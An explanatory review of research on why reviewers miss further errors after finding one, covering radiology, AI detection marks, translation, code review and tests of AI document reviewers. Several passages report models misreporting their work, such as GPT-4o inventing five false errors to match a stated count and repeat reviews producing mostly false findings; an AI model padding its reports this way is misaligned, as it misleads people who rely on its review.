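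A participant in a letter experiment knows that every target is a T, but a document reviewer has no complete list of possible errors. She may be looking for misspellings, wrong dates, missing evidence and faulty inferences at once, and the first error she finds may determine which of these she has in mind afterwards. Players of the game Airport Scanner missed more second objects when these were unlike the first, which suggests that such variety strengthens the effect for errors unlike the first one found. This reason to expect a stronger effect in documents has more experimental support than the others, although the usual measure exaggerated the size of the effect in the game.

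Surface errors and deeper ones may differ enough to affect whether finding one kind leads people to miss the other. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* describes a writing course in which university students trained in peer review. By the end, they were better at identifying surface errors and raised far fewer false alarms, but they had not improved at identifying problems with the text as a whole. Skill at finding one kind of error evidently doesn't guarantee skill at finding the other, but this doesn't mean that looking for one interferes with finding the other.

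Finally, a reviewer usually writes something down between finds. A participant who clicks on a T resumes the search almost at once, but a reviewer may take a minute to write a comment on a wrong date. Writing the comment should weaken the short-lived causes of the effect, such as the attentional blink and the need to keep the error in mind. Of the inferences about documents, this one has the strongest support, because the loss disappeared in the letter experiment that interrupted the search after the first find.

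The same isn't true of the causes that depend on what the reviewer believes. A written comment shows her that she has done some of her job, and several may look like a complete review. Writing also takes time. If she has an hour for the whole report and spends ten minutes explaining the consequences of the wrong date, she has ten minutes less to check page 19.

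## What happens when a tool or a colleague has already marked an error?

Suppose a colleague has already flagged the wrong date on page 2 when the reviewer opens the 30-page report. If she then overlooks the reversed conclusion on page 19, this isn't strictly a subsequent search miss, because she didn't find the first error herself. But the colleague's comment, or a mark made by software, could still be the reason she overlooked it.

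A reader might miss fewer further errors when a colleague has already marked a wrong date than when she finds it herself. She spends no effort on finding the date or writing about it, and she has less reason to feel that she has done her share of the work. But the mark draws her attention to one place, possibly at the expense of others, and she may believe that the colleague has checked the rest.

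This belief is partly reasonable. Suppose that one report in five contains a reversed conclusion and that the colleague notices 40% of them. If he has read the whole report and flagged only the date, the chance that it contains a reversed conclusion falls from 20% to 13%. That might justify slightly less care, but not skimming. The reviewer often can't tell how far the colleague read, and if he stopped after the first chapter, the lack of a comment on page 19 is no evidence that the page is correct.

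### Contrast dye and computer marks

Contrast dye, used in the abdominal studies, is one of two methods radiologists have tried for making abnormalities easier to find. Adamo and colleagues report that it increased subsequent search misses in an experiment by Franken and colleagues, where radiologists missed more abnormalities outside the enhanced area than they did on plain films. Both methods might have been expected to reduce such misses.

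Dye is only loosely comparable to a colleague's comment, because its use doesn't mean that someone has found an abnormality. Doctors also usually order an examination with dye to answer a question about a particular organ, and a radiologist may treat everything else as irrelevant to that question.

The other method is computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. Adamo and colleagues cite an experiment that tested an idealised version of this on chest films. Sixteen readers judged 57 films, each once with an added nodule and once without. About half the films also showed some other abnormality. A white dot marked every nodule, and readers were told to accept or reject the dot before describing anything else.

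The dots helped with the nodules, which readers reported more often than in an earlier experiment without dots (49 against 43). Detection of the other abnormalities still got worse when a marked nodule was present. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, fell from 0.68 without a nodule to 0.65 with a marked one. This drop was significant on a one-sided test and did not differ significantly from the drop in the earlier experiment (P = .52).

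The marks did not remove the effect or measurably increase it. They may have made readers more reluctant to report anything else (P = .052), which the researchers took as a possible sign that readers were searching less. But because every nodule had a dot and no other spot did, only the comparison with the earlier experiment can separate the dot's effect from the nodule's, and that comparison could easily miss a small difference.

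A later experiment on chest CT gave a more encouraging result. Fifteen radiology trainees read 51 scans, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. This time the nodules were the scored targets, and the added abnormalities were of other kinds. Adding them did not make the readers significantly worse at finding nodules, so there was no effect for marks to reduce. In a later session, with marks pointing to the nodules, the readers detected nodules much more accurately and were no worse at detecting the other, unmarked abnormalities.

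This is fairly good evidence that marks on one kind of finding don't necessarily make people miss another. The marks also helped readers find the nodules faster, which may have left them more time for the rest of the scan. But the readers had already done the same task without marks, and any familiarity with the scans could have offset a drop in how well they detected other findings.

### Marks in the wrong place

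Real software overlooks some targets and marks harmless spots. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) studied how such mistakes affect the rest of the search. They asked 163 people to look for a T among Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T.

One group searched without marks. For the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display that contained a T and in half of the displays that didn't. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

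| Share of Ts found | Circles usually right | Circles usually wrong | No circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Circle on the T** | 89% | 84% | – |
| **Circle on another letter** | 42% | 62% | – |
| **All displays with a T** | 78% | 67% | 63% |

The more reliable circles helped overall, but when they were in the wrong place, participants found far fewer Ts than people who saw no circles. The less reliable circles did no measurable harm. The loss seems to depend on how much people had come to rely on the circles, because if a circle caused misses just by catching the eye, it should have done so in both groups.

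Giving up early was also partly sensible. When a circle marked an L, there was a T elsewhere in only 20% of cases in the group with the more reliable circles, compared with 43% in the group with the less reliable ones. Participants in the first group who had picked up these odds had good reason to search less, even though they missed some Ts as a result.

Moher and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Drew and colleagues, in which people missed more targets when a mark highlighted something else. Participants looked at less of the display when it had marks.

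Neither result quite matches the case of the wrong date. In the experiment with Ts, no display held two targets, so a misplaced circle always surrounded an ordinary letter, as if the colleague had flagged a correct date. When a circle was on the T, participants pressed a key and moved on, so the experiment can't show whether people who accept a correct mark then overlook a second target.

Trust also plays a role in work with mammograms. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, taught people without medical training to recognise a few kinds of mass in breast tissue. In their first experiment, 40 participants each searched 400 images, half of which contained a mass. Of the images with a mass, 60% had a software mark on the mass, 20% had a mark somewhere else, and 20% had no mark.

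In an earlier study with a similar design, Kunar and colleagues found that people missed more cancers when the marks were wrong or absent than when they never had marks. Kunar and Watson tried to counter this over-reliance by warning participants that the marks could make them miss a cancer. A one-sentence warning made no difference. A stronger warning, combined with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced misses when the marks were in the wrong place, but not in a third experiment, where only 10% of images contained a target.

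These results support the idea that people miss unmarked targets because they trust the marks, although telling people to ignore the marks could work without changing anyone's trust. The third experiment is discouraging for document review, where serious errors may also be rare.

Radiologists can be affected too. Patient Care Online reported on a study in which Taplin and colleagues selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening examinations. When the software had not marked a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further evaluation than when they worked without the software. Taplin suggested that they may have been deferring to its interpretation. If so, some of them noticed the lesion but dismissed it because it was unmarked, which could happen even if the software had marked nothing else on the image.

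### What studies of current AI tools measure

Newer tools are more accurate, but studies of them tend to score the kind of finding that the tool marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that radiologists detect more lung nodules on CT scans with AI assistance than without it. That result doesn't show whether radiologists also become more likely to miss a broken rib on the same scan. To find out, researchers would have to score findings that the tool never marks, as the earlier CT experiment did.

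*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* gives an idea of how often a tool leaves the most important finding unmarked. In this reader study, radiologists in the United States and Japan judged whether the AI system had marked the most concerning nodule in each cancer case. They thought it had in 89% of the American cases and 75% of the Japanese ones. In 4% of the American cases, it had missed the most concerning nodule but marked other concerning findings.

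The most important case here, in which the AI marks a less serious finding but misses a more serious one, was therefore uncommon in the American study. But the percentages depend on what the radiologists noticed. A radiologist who overlooked an unmarked nodule could not have reported that the AI had missed it, so the true figure may be higher.

Large trials don't settle the question either. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening. Screening with AI support detected substantially more cancers (244) than having two radiologists read each examination without AI (203). However, the AI also decided which examinations needed a second radiologist, and the radiologists looked at each image without the AI's marks before seeing them. A trial that counts cancers per 1,000 women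 may also reveal little about second lesions, because a woman recalled for her first lesion already counts as a success.

Conti and colleagues warn that a radiologist using AI could miss a second lesion. In their hypothetical example, the radiologist agrees with an AI tool about a suspicious mass in one breast, stops searching, and misses a small cluster of calcium deposits in the other. They class the influence of AI on such misses as theoretical. They also suggest that AI could reduce satisfaction of search by prompting radiologists to review the whole image. Both predictions are plausible, but they report no measurements that would help to choose between them.

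### Comments on program code

In software development, several people often review the same change to a program, and each can see the others' earlier comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether a visible comment about one bug affects which other bugs a reviewer finds. This resembles the case of the colleague who has flagged a date, since the comment identifies a real error and the reviewer has to keep looking for more.

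Spadini and colleagues had 85 developers review code and take part in a psychological experiment. The experiment suggested that 70% of them were prone to availability bias, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. A visible comment might therefore narrow their search to the kind of bug it described.

Reviewers who saw a comment about a kind of bug they would usually overlook were more likely to find another bug of that kind. The comment had no detectable effect on whether they found other kinds. The researchers conclude that existing comments act as "positive reminders" and that developers need not hide them from later reviewers. A perceptual set would explain the improvement, but it would also lead reviewers to miss more bugs of other kinds, which the experiment did not find.

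With 85 participants, though, a moderate loss could have gone undetected, so the result is reassuring only about large losses. If the researchers had divided the participants into just two equal groups, and half of each group had found a particular bug, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. That is nearly twice the corrected loss in the experiment with dark and faint Ts.

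### Marked errors in translations

The clearest figures for unmarked errors in text come from translation. For *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to judge English-to-German translations in segments averaging 18 words. A tool based on the language model GPT-4 had already marked passages as errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks before scoring each segment from 0 to 100.

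To check whether the translators were paying attention, the researchers damaged some of the translations and left the damage unmarked. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in nonsense about squirrels. The AI tool had marked a wrong pronoun in the same sentence, but the nonsense, a worse error, had no mark.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked the planted error** | 56% | 71% |
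| **Scored the damaged version below the original** | 86% | 76% |

Translators who worked with AI marks were 15 percentage points more likely to mark the planted errors. On this measure, the marks helped them find errors that the AI had not marked, whereas over-reliance would have led them to miss more.

The AI marks may have made translators more willing to mark errors without making them any better at noticing them. Without AI marks, translators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases but marked the planted error in only 56%. Some of the lower scores will be due to chance, but many translators probably noticed the nonsense and didn't bother to mark it. With AI marks, they were less likely to score the damaged version lower, perhaps because their scores also reflected the other faults the AI had pointed out.

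Zouhar and colleagues also looked for signs of over-reliance on the marks. The translators made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not become more passive over time. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the one just after it. Seeing the tool miss something obvious apparently made them more sceptical of it, at least for a while.

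When the AI had marked nothing in a segment, translators usually added nothing either. The researchers take this as confirmation that the AI finds most errors, but translators who trusted it too much would do the same. Their responses to the planted errors show that they weren't simply accepting whatever the AI gave them. But nonsense about squirrels is much easier to notice than a missing "not" in an otherwise fluent sentence, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have caught such an omission.

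### When marks cost detection elsewhere

The losses were clearest when people could stop searching whenever they liked and had reason to trust that the marks covered what they were looking for. This was true of participants who saw the more reliable circles. The translators were less free to stop because they had to score every segment, and each segment took only a few seconds to read. In the CT experiment, the marks covered only nodules, so the absence of a mark gave readers no reason to think an area was free of other abnormalities.

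The reviewer of a 30-page report is free to skim, so how closely she reads depends a good deal on what she thinks has already been checked. If a spelling checker has underlined a typo on page 2, she is unlikely to assume that it has also checked the reasoning on page 19. She might well assume this of an AI tool that has commented on dates, sources and arguments throughout the report. A tool that is excellent with dates and poor with arguments could then be riskier than one that is mediocre with both, because its good work on dates would lead her to trust it too much on arguments. Nobody seems to have tested this with documents.

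Counting all the errors reviewers find could easily hide such a loss. Suppose a report contains eight minor errors, which the tool marks, and two serious ones, which it doesn't. If the rates from the experiment with the more reliable circles applied, a reviewer would find, on average, about 8.0 of the ten errors with the tool and 6.3 without it. But she would find only 0.8 of the two serious errors with the tool, compared with 1.3 without it.

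## Do AI models that review documents show the effect?

There is no good evidence that AI reviewers miss errors because they have already found others. The closest test found no measurable sign of this, but it could detect only one specific form of the effect.

A first find would also have to work differently in a language model than in a person. The reviewer in the earlier example flags the wrong date on page 2 before she sees page 19. A model that receives the whole report at once has already processed page 19 before it writes its first comment, so the comment can't change how the model read that page. The comment can still affect the rest of the review, because what the model writes next depends partly on what it has already written. AI agents that open a document in stages are more like the human reviewer.

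### Planted errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The preprints were too new to be in any of the models' training data. The errors were of four types, each at three levels of severity. These examples come from the astrophysics papers.

| | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
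|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | "Affect" for "effect" | An expanding phase called a contracting one | An abstract that contradicts the paper |
| **Mathematics** | A flipped sign in a minor term | A sum turned into a product | A term with the wrong units |
| **Numbers** | 0.34 changed to 0.35 in the abstract | −1.5 changed to −5.1 | Two shares of a whole that add up to 115% |
| **Citations** | A cited 14.3% changed to 16.5% | Observations described as simulations | An upper limit turned into a lower one |

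The researchers made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy contained four errors, one of each type. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so its copies contained three errors each. Across the three copies of a paper, every combination of error type and severity occurred once.

The researchers tested twelve reviewer systems. Six were single calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or long, detailed instructions. Two more used Claude Code, an agent that can read files and run programs, with the same two prompts. The other four were Skepthical (the researchers' own system), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (tested only on astrophysics) and two small models trained for reviewing.

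The weakest system found 1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 2% in machine learning, while the best found 71% and 81%. A panel of three language models judged whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers checked the panel's verdicts for a single paper and agreed with 127 out of 132. In the other five cases, the panel had counted an error as found and the researcher disagreed.

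### Whether a blatant error hides its neighbours

The researchers randomized the order of severities separately for each type of error. A subtle mathematical error might therefore appear in the same copy as a blatant citation error for one paper and a subtle citation error for another. This let them test whether reviewers were more likely to miss an error when another error in the same copy was blatant.

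Reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst neighbour was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The 47% figure is based on only about 13 of the 357 errors, because all three neighbours are subtle only about once in 27 cases, so the useful comparison is between clear and blatant. Detection was 4.9 percentage points lower when the worst neighbour was blatant than when it was clear, with a 95% interval from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. There was also no significant effect in a statistical model that controlled for each error's own severity and type, the paper and the reviewer system.

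The interval includes a loss as large as the roughly 11 points that remained after correction in the experiment with dark and faint Ts. But the two figures measure different things, because the experiment with Ts compared searchers who had found another target with searchers who had no other target to find, whereas here there were always other errors to find.

This makes the test much less sensitive than the interval suggests. Finding any of the neighbours, blatant or not, could make a reviewer more likely to miss other errors, and a reviewer would usually find at least one neighbour. The more capable systems found about 62% of blatant errors and 45% of the rest. If they found each error independently, they would find at least one neighbour in about 90% of cases where one was blatant and in 83% of cases where none was. If finding another error lowered detection by 11 points, these two groups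 would therefore differ by less than one point, which is too little for this experiment to detect. The experiment could still reveal any additional harm caused by blatant errors in particular.

The severity labels are also a problem because they don't consistently measure salience or harm. The researchers classed typos as subtle, so a typo that distracts a reviewer from a false premise would count as a subtle neighbour. Yet on the machine-learning papers, reviewers found 71% of the "subtle" general errors and only 45% of the "clear" ones. Grouping the neighbours by how often reviewers found them would be better, and anyone could do this with the verdicts that Zubeldia and colleagues have released.

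The design also can't test whether the presence of other errors matters, because no copy had only one planted error. Testing this would take twelve copies of each paper, or 60 for five papers. The researchers decided against it because it would have cost about as much as the whole astrophysics benchmark, which had about $520 in logged charges. Even then, each copy would still contain any mistakes already in the paper. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges considered only 2.8% of them clearly false.

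In a separate analysis, the researchers found that detecting one error in a paper did not strongly predict detecting another. The number of errors a system found varied from paper to paper about as much as it would if detections were independent (the ratio of observed to expected variation was 1.04). If finding one error suppressed finding others, the ratio should be below 1. However, the reviewers read each copy of a paper separately, and only 18 of the 66 possible pairs of errors in a paper were in the same copy, so suppression could have occurred only within those pairs. Papers whose errors were all hard to find would also raise the ratio and could hide some suppression.

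### Files with more errors in them

Another approach is to vary the number of planted errors. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this with security vulnerabilities in program code, partly to learn whether language models stop after finding the most obvious one. They put one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and told five models to find them all. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which they considered the best of the five.

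| Planted in each file | C: share found | C: average number found | Python: share found | Python: average number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 94.4% | 0.9 | 51.1% | 0.5 |
| **3** | 62.2% | 1.9 | 40.1% | 1.2 |
| **5** | 54.3% | 2.7 | 50.6% | 2.5 |
| **9** | 46.4% | 4.2 | 59.4% | 5.3 |

In C, the share of vulnerabilities the model found fell by half as their number rose. JavaScript and C++ showed similar declines. The researchers describe this as models "giving up" after a few finds. That doesn't fit the Python results, where the model found a larger share when there were nine vulnerabilities than when there was one. In every language, the model also listed more vulnerabilities as the researchers added more, so it wasn't stopping at a fixed number.

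The decline in C may partly reflect how the files were made. A language model inserted the vulnerabilities, and the paper describes no check that it inserted all of them. If it inserted only five of nine, a reviewer that found all five would score 56%. The model may also have started with the vulnerabilities that best suited each file, and added more contrived ones only when it had to insert nine. Some of the published results also look unreliable, because the Python figures for one model, Mistral, are identical to its C figures.

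Even a well-made benchmark of this kind would show only that errors are harder to find when a document contains others. The presence of the other errors could cause this, whether or not the model has already found one. The experiment suggests that crowding matters for some models, but all five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model may also miss an error because of where it is. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, reports that models detected errors best near the end of a document, next best near the beginning and worst in the middle. If a model catches a wrong date on page 2 and misses a reversed conclusion in the middle of the report, the conclusion's position alone could explain the miss. To test whether catching the date contributed, an experimenter would have to keep the conclusion on the same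 page in the versions with and without the wrong date.

### Counting Ts

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, gave AI models a task close to the original laboratory one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each asked to count the Ts in 300 images. Each image contained 8, 16 or 32 black letters, of which one to four were Ts and the rest were Ls. If finding one T makes a model miss the next, its counts should be too low, especially when there are several Ts.

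Claude counted the Ts correctly 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3% of the time. Neither model's errors leaned significantly towards counting too few (p = 0.13 and p = 0.16), and they did not shift further in that direction as the number of Ts or the number of letters increased. If each T after the first had carried an extra 11% chance of being missed, the models would have been exactly right only about 85% of the time, so the results rule out an effect of that size in this task.

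Wick's result doesn't show that the models differ from people, because Wick collected no human data and only sketched the expected undercount. People who know they must give a total and have unlimited time may not undercount either. The task was also much easier for the models than searching for black Ts was for the students in the experiment with matched displays.

In another of Wick's experiments, the models only had to say whether an image contained a T. GPT-5.5 generated about 12.5 extra reasoning tokens for each additional letter when there was no T, but only 3.8 when there was one. This would make sense if it usually stopped searching once it found a T. When it had to count, it kept searching, and it used over a thousand tokens in the most crowded images. It seems to have stopped when it could answer the question, which is sensible and not a subsequent search miss.

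The experiment is weak evidence about reviewing text. The model knew that it only had to find Ts, and a T is unmistakable once located. A document reviewer has to work out what counts as an error, and usually nobody asks it how many there are. At most, the result shows that finding one target doesn't inevitably make a model worse at finding the next.

### A second review of the same text

If an AI reviewer stops too early, asking it to review the text again should reveal many of the errors it missed. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 artefacts: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

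In one version of the second round, the reviewer first asked questions about the artefact, and a separate session of the model answered them as the author. A new session then reviewed the artefact with these questions and answers. In another version, the new session started from scratch. The table shows the average number of findings per artefact, with both rounds combined.

| | Planted errors found | False findings |
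|---|---|---|
| **One review** | 2.64 | 5.23 |
| **Second review with questions and answers** | 3.03 | 8.47 |
| **Second review from scratch** | 3.10 | 9.70 |

With questions and answers, the second round produced roughly nine false findings for every new true one. About two of the five planted errors were still undetected, which counts against Song's argument that a reviewer under pressure to find something new invents it once the real errors run out. Some of the false findings may be genuine flaws, since a program classed every finding that matched no planted error as false. The small rise in true findings is also uncertain, because when the program accepted looser matches, a single review found more planted errors than the two rounds with questions and answers.

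When the model reviewed each artefact again from scratch, it found 18% of the errors it had missed in the first round (0.43 of about 2.33 per artefact), whereas the first round had found 53% of all the errors. The model therefore tended to miss the same errors each time, much as people repeatedly miss the same faint letters.

This could mean that those errors were harder to find. But a subsequent search miss could also happen twice, because the new session met the same obvious errors as the first. It evidently found many of them again, as duplicate findings rose from 1.43 to 5.60 per artefact. Song could have separated these explanations by correcting the errors found in the first round before starting the second. If the model then found errors it had missed twice before, the obvious ones had probably caused the misses.

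### Missed or left out

An AI reviewer that lists three of five errors may have failed to detect the other two, or it may have detected them and left them out. It is hard to tell which happened from the length of the list. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find errors in 123 short essay passages, each with three to seven language errors. Some prompts stated the number of errors, sometimes incorrectly.

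When the number of errors stated in the prompt rose by four, the GPT and Claude models listed 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The stated number hardly affected the two Gemini models, which listed two or three errors too few whatever it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving the correct number raised the models' scores for how many errors they listed by 0.22, but their scores for correcting the right ones by only 0.04. In one case, GPT-4o had found one of four errors. When it was told that there were six, it repeated that error and added five false ones.

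Asking the models for more errors mostly produced longer lists rather than more true findings. The models had probably not detected the missing errors, since they could have reported any they were holding back. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) gives similar evidence from vision-language models asked to list the items in an image. In one set of tests, between 76% and 99% of the items they missed were missing from every repeated answer. Telling the models not to miss any made no measurable difference.

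False findings may vary more between runs than misses do. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the software security company Snyk had language models scan the same code five times and used the findings of its own commercial tool as the reference. Nearly half of the vulnerabilities that only the language models reported appeared in just one scan. Some of these extra reports may be real vulnerabilities that Snyk's tool missed. Either way, a single scan gives only a sample of what a model might report.

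Telling a model which kinds of error to look for helps much more than telling it how many to look for. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code found 29% of the planted errors in astrophysics when asked only for a referee report. It found 53% with a 471-word prompt that described four kinds of error, and 61% with the full instructions.

With the short request, the model may have noticed some of these additional errors but not thought them worth mentioning, since a journal referee doesn't normally list every decimal error. But better checking must account for some of the gain, because the agent wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers with the full instructions and none with the short request. A model's list can therefore be short because of how it understood the task, even if finding one error didn't distract it from others.

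### Narrow instructions

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, studied this more directly and compared the result with satisfaction of search. Four models received 64 short written descriptions of medical images. Each description mentioned a lung nodule and a dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure.

| Share of dangerous findings reported | Asked for all significant findings | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule | Told to report only the nodule |
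|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

Newer or larger models did not always do better. In its usable answers, GPT-5 reported none of the dangerous findings under either narrow instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96% of them, and in one case wrote that it could not ethically ignore a critical finding.

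Shin calls these omissions a machine analogue of satisfaction of search, but the comparison is misleading because the instruction caused them, not a first find. Every description included the nodule, so the experiment never compared how the models did with and without it. When asked to report every finding, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time, despite the nodule. If anything, this is mild evidence against a subsequent search miss effect, although the descriptions were so short and explicit that the models hardly had to search.

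Shin's main comparison, with inattentional blindness, fits better. Inattentional blindness occurs when people concentrating on one task fail to notice something unexpected, as when radiologists looking for lung nodules overlooked a picture of a gorilla in a scan. But the models may have detected the dangerous finding and left it out because nobody had asked for it. In a follow-up experiment, asking a single question about the nodule cut the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189 and almost eliminated mentions of the dangerous findings. With three questions, the answers grew longer again and Claude Haiku reported 88% of the dangerous findings. The omissions seem to depend largely on how much the model interprets the prompt as asking for.

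This still matters for document review, because someone who asks a model to check the dates in a 30-page report may hear nothing about the reversed conclusion on page 19 and could easily take the silence as approval. But a different instruction would fix this, whether or not the report contained a wrong date.

### Human mechanisms with a possible counterpart

Of the explanations proposed for why people miss further errors, early stopping most plausibly applies to language models too. A model has to stop listing errors at some point, and the findings it has already written could make it more likely to stop. Pushkar and colleagues found some signs of incomplete lists, but they did not test whether earlier findings caused the model to stop.

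Expectation is another possible cause. Yang's experiment shows that some models adjust their lists to a stated number of errors, though they may just be following the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's own first find changes how many more errors it expects. That number could rise or fall, as it could for human reviewers.

A model might also develop something like a perceptual set. After it has written three comments about wrong dates, it may be more likely to write a fourth than to comment on the argument. The neighbour test could not detect this, because each copy contained only one planted error of each type. Researchers could test for it by planting a reversed conclusion in two versions of a report, adding two wrong dates to only one of them, and comparing the results.

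The explanations based on limited attention and memory apply less well to AI models. A model has no obvious equivalent of the recovery time behind an attentional blink. It also doesn't need to hold a found error in memory, because its earlier comments remain in the text it uses to generate the next one. Models can still have trouble using everything in a very long document, but that happens whether or not they have found an error.

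The effect also depends on how the system is built. Skepthical checks citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues in separate modules that run at the same time and combine their results at the end. A typo found by the general module therefore can't interfere with the equation check. It could still affect the final report if the merging step drops some findings.

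## Do people who review long AI-written documents miss serious errors after an obvious one?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, so the claim is an inference. It assumes that an effect found with X-rays, letter displays and typos also occurs in long documents, lasts for many pages after the first error is found, and makes reviewers miss the most harmful errors. The closest evidence comes from recent studies of how many errors doctors find in medical notes and reports, many of them written by AI. Doctors missed many of the errors, but none of these studies compared how often they found a serious error with and without an obvious one in the same document.

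### How many errors people find

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to check AI-written summaries of medical conversations and hospital records by highlighting anything important in the source text that the summary had left out. In 38 reviews without further help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average. GPT-5 produced the answer key, and on a sample of documents it agreed with two clinicians almost as well as they agreed with each other.

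The summaries left out about 6 important sentences per document in one of the two data sets and about 56 in the other, so a clinician who missed one omission usually had many others to find. The 50.4% figure already reflects any misses the other omissions caused, but nobody measured how often clinicians would have found the same omissions if each had appeared alone.

In another 37 reviews, software flagged likely omissions. The flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found about half of the remaining 43.3%, much the same rate as without the software. The flags don't seem to have made clinicians worse at finding unflagged omissions, which matches the result when marks pointed to nodules on chest CT scans. But the unflagged omissions may have been easier to find than the flagged ones, and three clinicians are a very small sample.

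Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collect several other published figures.

- Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors for physicians to find. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of them.
- Two physicians judged whether clinical notes contained an error, and were right 81% and 69% of the time.
- Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve radiologists on text with missing words. They noticed 61.8% of the gaps on average, but individual radiologists ranged from 42% to 92%.

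People can catch more errors than this. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be because misheard words often look wrong on the page, unlike fluent false statements. The same review suggests that omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. In the study by Biro and colleagues, however, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

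All these texts are much shorter than a 30-page report. The summaries that Bedi and colleagues used averaged between 17 and 27 sentences, so the clinicians never had to read another seventeen pages after finding an error.

### Readings with more planted errors

If finding one error makes people miss others, they should find a smaller share of the errors in documents that contain more of them. Data from *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check of this. *RadMatch* used a language model to rewrite 100 CT reports in three versions each, planting up to seven errors in a version. Two radiologists compared each version with the original report and logged every error they saw, without knowing what the model had planted.

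| Errors planted | Errors logged per reading | Rough share of the number planted |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.1 | – |
| **1–2** | 1.3 | 87% |
| **3–4** | 2.7 | 77% |
| **5–7** | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column assumes that each group averaged the midpoint of its range (1.5, 3.5 and 6 errors). Corbière and colleagues report only the overall range, 70% to 84%. Few of the logged errors can have been false alarms, since the radiologists logged only three in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

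A subsequent search miss effect would produce a decline, but probably not one this large. If radiologists found 85% of errors until their first find and 74% afterwards, the share found would fall from about 82% in the first group to 76% in the last. Something else must then explain part of the decline, unless each further find makes radiologists even more likely to miss the remaining errors. The radiologists may have logged two neighbouring errors as one, or the model may have planted smaller errors when it had to plant six. The published figures are counts, so they don't show which planted errors a radiologist found or whether the missed ones came after a find.

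The study also shows how hard it is to judge which errors are serious. The model was supposed to plant only clinically significant errors, but the radiologists rated just 29% of the errors they logged as significant. Two radiologists reading the same report agreed fairly well on which versions had more errors (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on which had the greater number of significant errors (0.40). If experts disagree this much, a study's finding on whether reviewers miss serious errors could depend on who rated the errors.

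### One error as a sign of others

A reviewer who has found one error in an AI-written document probably has good reason to expect more. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial products that write clinical notes. The products wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, none involving a real patient. A panel of AI models verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes.

The same audit verified 618 failures across 177 flawed notes, or about 3.5 per flawed note. If the failures had been spread randomly across all the notes, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one. Differences between the products or a few very bad notes may account for much of this clustering, and the panel may have counted some mistakes more than once. Still, finding one failure in such a note should usually raise a reader's estimate of how many remain.

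Some of the serious failures were not obvious. Two of the three products recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. A sentence like this looks normal, so a doctor will notice that it must be false only if she remembers that the patient was on the telephone.

### When it makes sense to stop

Whether further errors matter depends on what happens to the document after the review. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 reports, each containing three serious errors, if a reviewer started with a 50% chance of noticing each error. In the first case she stops at her first find, in the second she reads to the end and her chance stays at 50%, and in the third she reads to the end but her chance falls to 40% after the first find.

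| | Reports she rejects | Errors she finds | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stops at the first find** | 875 | 875 | 2,125 |
| **Reads on equally well** | 875 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| **Reads on less well** | 875 | 1,375 | 1,625 |

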